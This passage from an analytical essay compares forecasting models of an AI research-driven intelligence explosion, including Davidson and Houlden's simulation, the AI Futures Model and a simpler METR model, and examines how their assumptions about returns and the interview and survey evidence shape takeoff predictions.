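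The evidence for the initial speed-up is mostly opinion and simple calculation. Surveys of researchers produced estimates that software progress would be 10 to 28 times faster, and a basic economic model produced an estimate of 15 times. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median partly because weaker AI systems would have found many of the easy improvements before full automation.

Their estimate of the limit is even more speculative. They assume that training the first fully automated researcher takes about 10^28 operations, while a human lifetime of learning takes about 10^24. That leaves room for a 10,000-fold improvement before AI learns as efficiently as people do. They then estimate how far a learning system could surpass the brain, for example by using better data or sharing what it learned directly with its copies. Multiplying the high-end guesses gives a factor of 10^14, which they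 cut to 10^10 because some of the gains may overlap.

### How much of the result comes from returns

We ran the published steps, changing one assumption at a time and keeping the others at their central values. The table shows how many years of AI progress occur in the first year after full automation.

| Assumption varied | Low value | Central value | High value |
|---|---|---|---|
| r of 0.4, 1.2 or 3.6 | 1.0 | 4.4 | 11 |
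| Initial speed-up of 2, 8 or 32 | 1.1 | 4.4 | 6.7 |
| Limit 6, 11 or 16 years away | 3.4 | 4.4 | 5.2 |

Returns, r, make the largest difference, mainly because a high r produces so much progress. With r at 3.6, software reaches its limit within the year, and nearly all of the improvement comes in the first three months. A weak initial speed-up limits progress about as much as a low r does. When r is 1.2, changing λ across its whole range makes almost no difference, because each doubling takes nearly as long as the one before.

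In the central case, acceleration after the initial jump contributes little. The jump makes progress eight times as fast. Over the next five months, the pace rises by another third, then starts to fall because r has dropped below 1. If the pace had stayed at eight times the old one, the first year would have brought 4 years of progress instead of 4.4.

The 57% chance of fitting three years of progress into one is weak evidence for convex returns, because even if r were exactly 1 in every run, an initial speed-up of six would be enough, and about 60% of the values in Davidson and Houlden's range are higher than that. The chance of fitting ten years into one depends more on r. With r fixed at 1, it would take an initial speed-up of 20 and a limit more than ten years away, and only about 10% of runs would have both. Letting r vary raises this to 18%.

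One of their variants supports the same conclusion. It models a gradual rise in automation, starting from today's AI, with a higher median r of 1.7 and a limit three years further away. The chance of ten years of AI progress in one year rises to 32%, while the chance of three years of progress in one year hardly changes, at 59%.

Progress can also jump if r is below 1, as in Eth and Davidson's example. With r at 0.6 and everything else at its central value, each doubling takes at least 15% longer than the one before. But the first takes only 11 days, so the pace takes about 15 months to fall back to the old rate of one doubling every three months. By then software has doubled 13 times, compared with five at the old rate. People outside the company would see the fastest improvement in the history of AI, even though progress was slowing the whole time.

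All these results assume that labour and computing power can replace each other fairly well (σ = 1). If the need for experiments limits progress much more, as in Whitfill and Wu's frontier estimate, both the initial speed-up and the later acceleration would be smaller.

### The AI Futures Project's model

The *AI Futures Model* (2025) covers a longer period, from today's AI to superintelligence. It comes from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that published *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which automated research leads to superintelligence within a few years. In the model, AI first takes over coding, then matches the best human researchers, and finally improves itself without human help. The supply of chips keeps growing throughout.

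The model represents returns mostly through "research taste", the skill of choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. Better taste gets more progress out of each experiment, but ideas also become harder to find. If taste improves fast enough, progress can keep accelerating without more chips or better coding, as it does in 38% of the simulations. In the median case, each doubling of research speed takes 20% longer than the last, which corresponds to an r of about 0.8 if no work is duplicated.

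In April 2025, the same group had used values of r between about 1.6 and 2.8, so each doubling took only around 70% as long as the last. Their estimate crossed the threshold in eight months, mainly because they changed how they estimated r. They had originally derived it from a guess about how long human researchers would need to reach the next milestone. The new estimate is based on how quickly AI has passed through the range of human ability on various measures.

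The forecasters also found an error in their earlier model of when AI would automate coding. The model implied that if AI permanently doubled the speed of software research, software efficiency would grow twice as fast forever, a kind of prediction Charles Jones had rejected in 1995. Correcting the error and lowering estimates of how much early AI systems help delayed the forecast by about two years. Other changes added another three. Together, the revisions moved the central date for superhuman coding from January 2027 to December 2031.

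A median r below 1 doesn't rule out a fast takeoff in this model, because more chips and better coding also contribute. With the parameters of Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, the model gives a 26% chance of going from automated coding to superintelligence within a year, and 43% within three years. His own estimates are higher, at 30% and 60%, mainly because the model leaves out the automation of chip production and of the wider economy.

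In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the forecasters, moved the median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project added two ways of estimating that date, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on how much AI speeds up their programmers.

In the second method, Kokotajlo estimates that AI makes programmers twice as fast, that the gain above their unaided speed doubles every five months, and that coding will be fully automated when AI makes them 20 times as fast. The gain then has to grow from 1 to 19 times their unaided speed, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, and puts full automation in spring 2028.

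The two new methods gave dates similar to the original method's, which Kokotajlo considers a reason to be somewhat more confident. But the same people chose the inputs for all three, and they acknowledge they may have unconsciously favoured values that confirmed their views.

In the August update, the forecasters also predicted a somewhat slower takeoff, because they had previously left out the time it takes to train a new model with improved methods. This agrees with Toby Ord's argument that generation time is important. Allowing for retraining hardly changed the results of Davidson and Houlden's simulation, which assumed that developers would use some of their software gains to shorten training runs.

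### A simpler model in which the loop slows down

METR's Thomas Kwa thought the AI Futures Model, with its 33 parameters, was too complicated and too sensitive to the trend in time horizons. The alternative in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) has eight. In the notation used here, its main equation is

dA/dt = (L/(1 − f))^α C^ζ A^(1−β)

L is the number of human researchers, C is computing power and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. Researchers concentrate on the remaining tasks, so automating half the tasks doubles their effective number. The exponents α and ζ measure how much research speeds up with more labour and more computing power, respectively. Kwa puts β between 0.3 and 1.

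AI never automates all research in this model, but as C·A grows, the share of tasks left to people eventually shrinks in proportion to (C·A)^(−v), where v is how quickly better AI leads to more automation. If the supply of chips and human staff stopped growing, progress would accelerate only if αv were greater than β. In Kwa's ranges, α is at most 0.35 and v at most 0.67, so αv can't exceed about 0.23, while β is at least 0.3. The equivalent of r is therefore always below 0.8, and a software intelligence explosion is impossible within these ranges.

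The model still predicts that AI will do 99% of AI research by about 2032. In most simulations, research output in 2035 is 300 to 3,000 times today's. The main reason is that the inputs keep growing. Until 2029, computing power grows 2.6-fold a year and the human workforce doubles every year. Both then grow more slowly. Raising β to 0.9 delays 99% automation only until 2034.

Kwa didn't design the model to forecast what happens after that. It has no separate measure of research taste, which drives the fastest takeoffs in the AI Futures Model. Kwa also deliberately chose cautious assumptions, so the absence of an explosion results from those assumptions and is not a finding about AI research. But the model shows how much could change even if returns were well below the threshold.

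### Precise results from uncertain guesses

The share of simulations in which progress keeps accelerating with a fixed stock of chips varies widely between models. It is about 60% for Davidson and Houlden, 49% for Tadepalli, 38% for the AI Futures Project (counting only better research taste) and zero for Kwa. Each figure mostly reflects the range of returns that the modellers considered plausible. Running a simulation 100,000 times reduces random error but doesn't improve the guesses that go into it.

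The AI Futures Model extrapolates time horizons, and one of its parameters sets whether each doubling is easier or harder than the last. According to Kwa, changing that parameter could move the date of automated coding from 2028 to 2049. Kokotajlo reports a smaller effect, with a plain exponential trend putting the date five years later than an accelerating one.

In June 2025, the pseudonymous critic titotal published a long critique arguing that the timeline models behind *AI 2027* were bad. In *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, the forecasters thanked titotal for finding a few mistakes but rejected most of the criticisms and denied that the problems made the model bad.

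The AI Futures Project defends modelling more generally. It acknowledges that many of its parameters are intuitive guesses and that nobody should trust its model completely. But it argues that people who forecast without a model also rely on guesses, which are harder to see and criticise. A reader who disagrees with one parameter in a published model can change it and see how much the forecast changes. The forecasters also believe that extrapolating trends has a better record than intuition alone.

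This is a good reason to publish such models, and doing so helped uncover the error about diminishing returns. But the models' percentages are not measurements. Davidson and Houlden say that readers should take at most one significant figure of their results seriously. Kokotajlo trusts the AI Futures Model less for predicting takeoff than for predicting the date of automated coding, and he thinks that disagreements about how to model takeoff currently matter more than better parameter estimates.

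### What researchers told interviewers

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports on interviews with 25 people in August and September 2025. Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, nine were in academia, and five were in the wider industry or at nonprofits. The interviewers asked them how AI would speed up AI research, whether this would feed back on itself, and whether they expected an intelligence explosion. They also asked about milestones, risks and possible rules.

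Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Seventeen described a similar path, in which AI starts as a coding assistant, takes over parts of research projects, and eventually carries out whole projects alone. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself.

But people can believe that AI can improve itself without expecting an explosion. In 16 interviews, participants gave technical reasons for doubting explosive growth. Eleven people mentioned computing power as a possible constraint, and five mentioned data. Fifteen distinguished between coming up with good research ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected the first to be harder for AI. Two said the hard part is telling good ideas from bad ones, since AI can already generate plenty of both. This skill is close to what the AI Futures Project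 calls research taste.

People at the leading companies mostly saw a fairly clear path to automated research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. The company researchers had seen rapid progress from the inside, some of which sceptics had said wouldn't happen. But people who already believe in rapid progress may be more likely to join these companies, which also have a financial interest in high expectations. Academics have the opposite incentive, and one said that raising the subject could get a person "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". We therefore can't infer from this split which group is better informed about returns.

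We can't infer from the sample how common these views are either. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and only 14% agreed. They recruited ten of the 25 participants through personal contacts and recommendations, and chose others because they had published on related subjects. The interviews took place before most of the acceleration that METR studied at Anthropic, so some participants may have changed their minds.

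The definition they gave participants is a bigger problem for the question of convexity. They described an intelligence explosion as each AI developing a better successor "faster and better than the last time", which results in exponential growth. But if each improvement is larger and arrives sooner than the last, growth is faster than exponential. Someone who expected steady exponential growth (r of about 1) and someone who expected the growth rate to keep rising (a higher r) could both have agreed with the definition.

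### What surveys can say about returns

Wording has caused similar problems in larger surveys. The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers several times since 2016. The AI Futures Project notes that in the 2023 survey, the median date was 2047 for machines outperforming people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of all occupations. A machine that outperforms people at every task should be able to do every job, so the 69-year gap is hard to explain as a considered view of the technology. Answers also changed a great deal depending on whether the survey asked how likely a milestone was by a given year, or by what year it would reach a given probability.

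One of the surveys that Davidson and Houlden used asked five researchers how much full automation would speed up AI progress. The average was fivefold when the researchers estimated the total directly, but 14-fold when they estimated each source of the speed-up separately. Davidson and Houlden's central case would change considerably depending on which average they used.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan doubt that capability is the main thing to forecast. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and think it may automate AI research, but argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended tasks.

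Their argument is mostly compatible with any value of r. Hospitals and courts may take years to adopt an AI system, even if it took only a few weeks to develop. But this wouldn't necessarily slow research inside an AI company, which can use its own systems as soon as they are ready. The gap between checkable and open-ended tasks is more relevant to returns. Research involves both, so slow progress on open-ended work could hold back the rest.

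Surveys would be more informative about returns if they asked about specific changes that researchers can picture. For *AI 2027*, forecasters asked AI researchers how much slower their work would be with a tenth of the computing power, and the answer was about 40%. In a power-law model, this means that the rate of progress is proportional to computing power raised to an exponent of about 0.22. Davidson and Houlden's simple model uses 0.5, so the same cut would slow progress by 68%. The researchers' answer may be wrong, especially for such a large cut, but we can compare it with an experiment. A similar question could ask how much more work the latest doubling of efficiency took than the one before. Field and colleagues didn't ask this, but we would learn much more about the shape of the curve from the answer than from whether someone expects an intelligence explosion.
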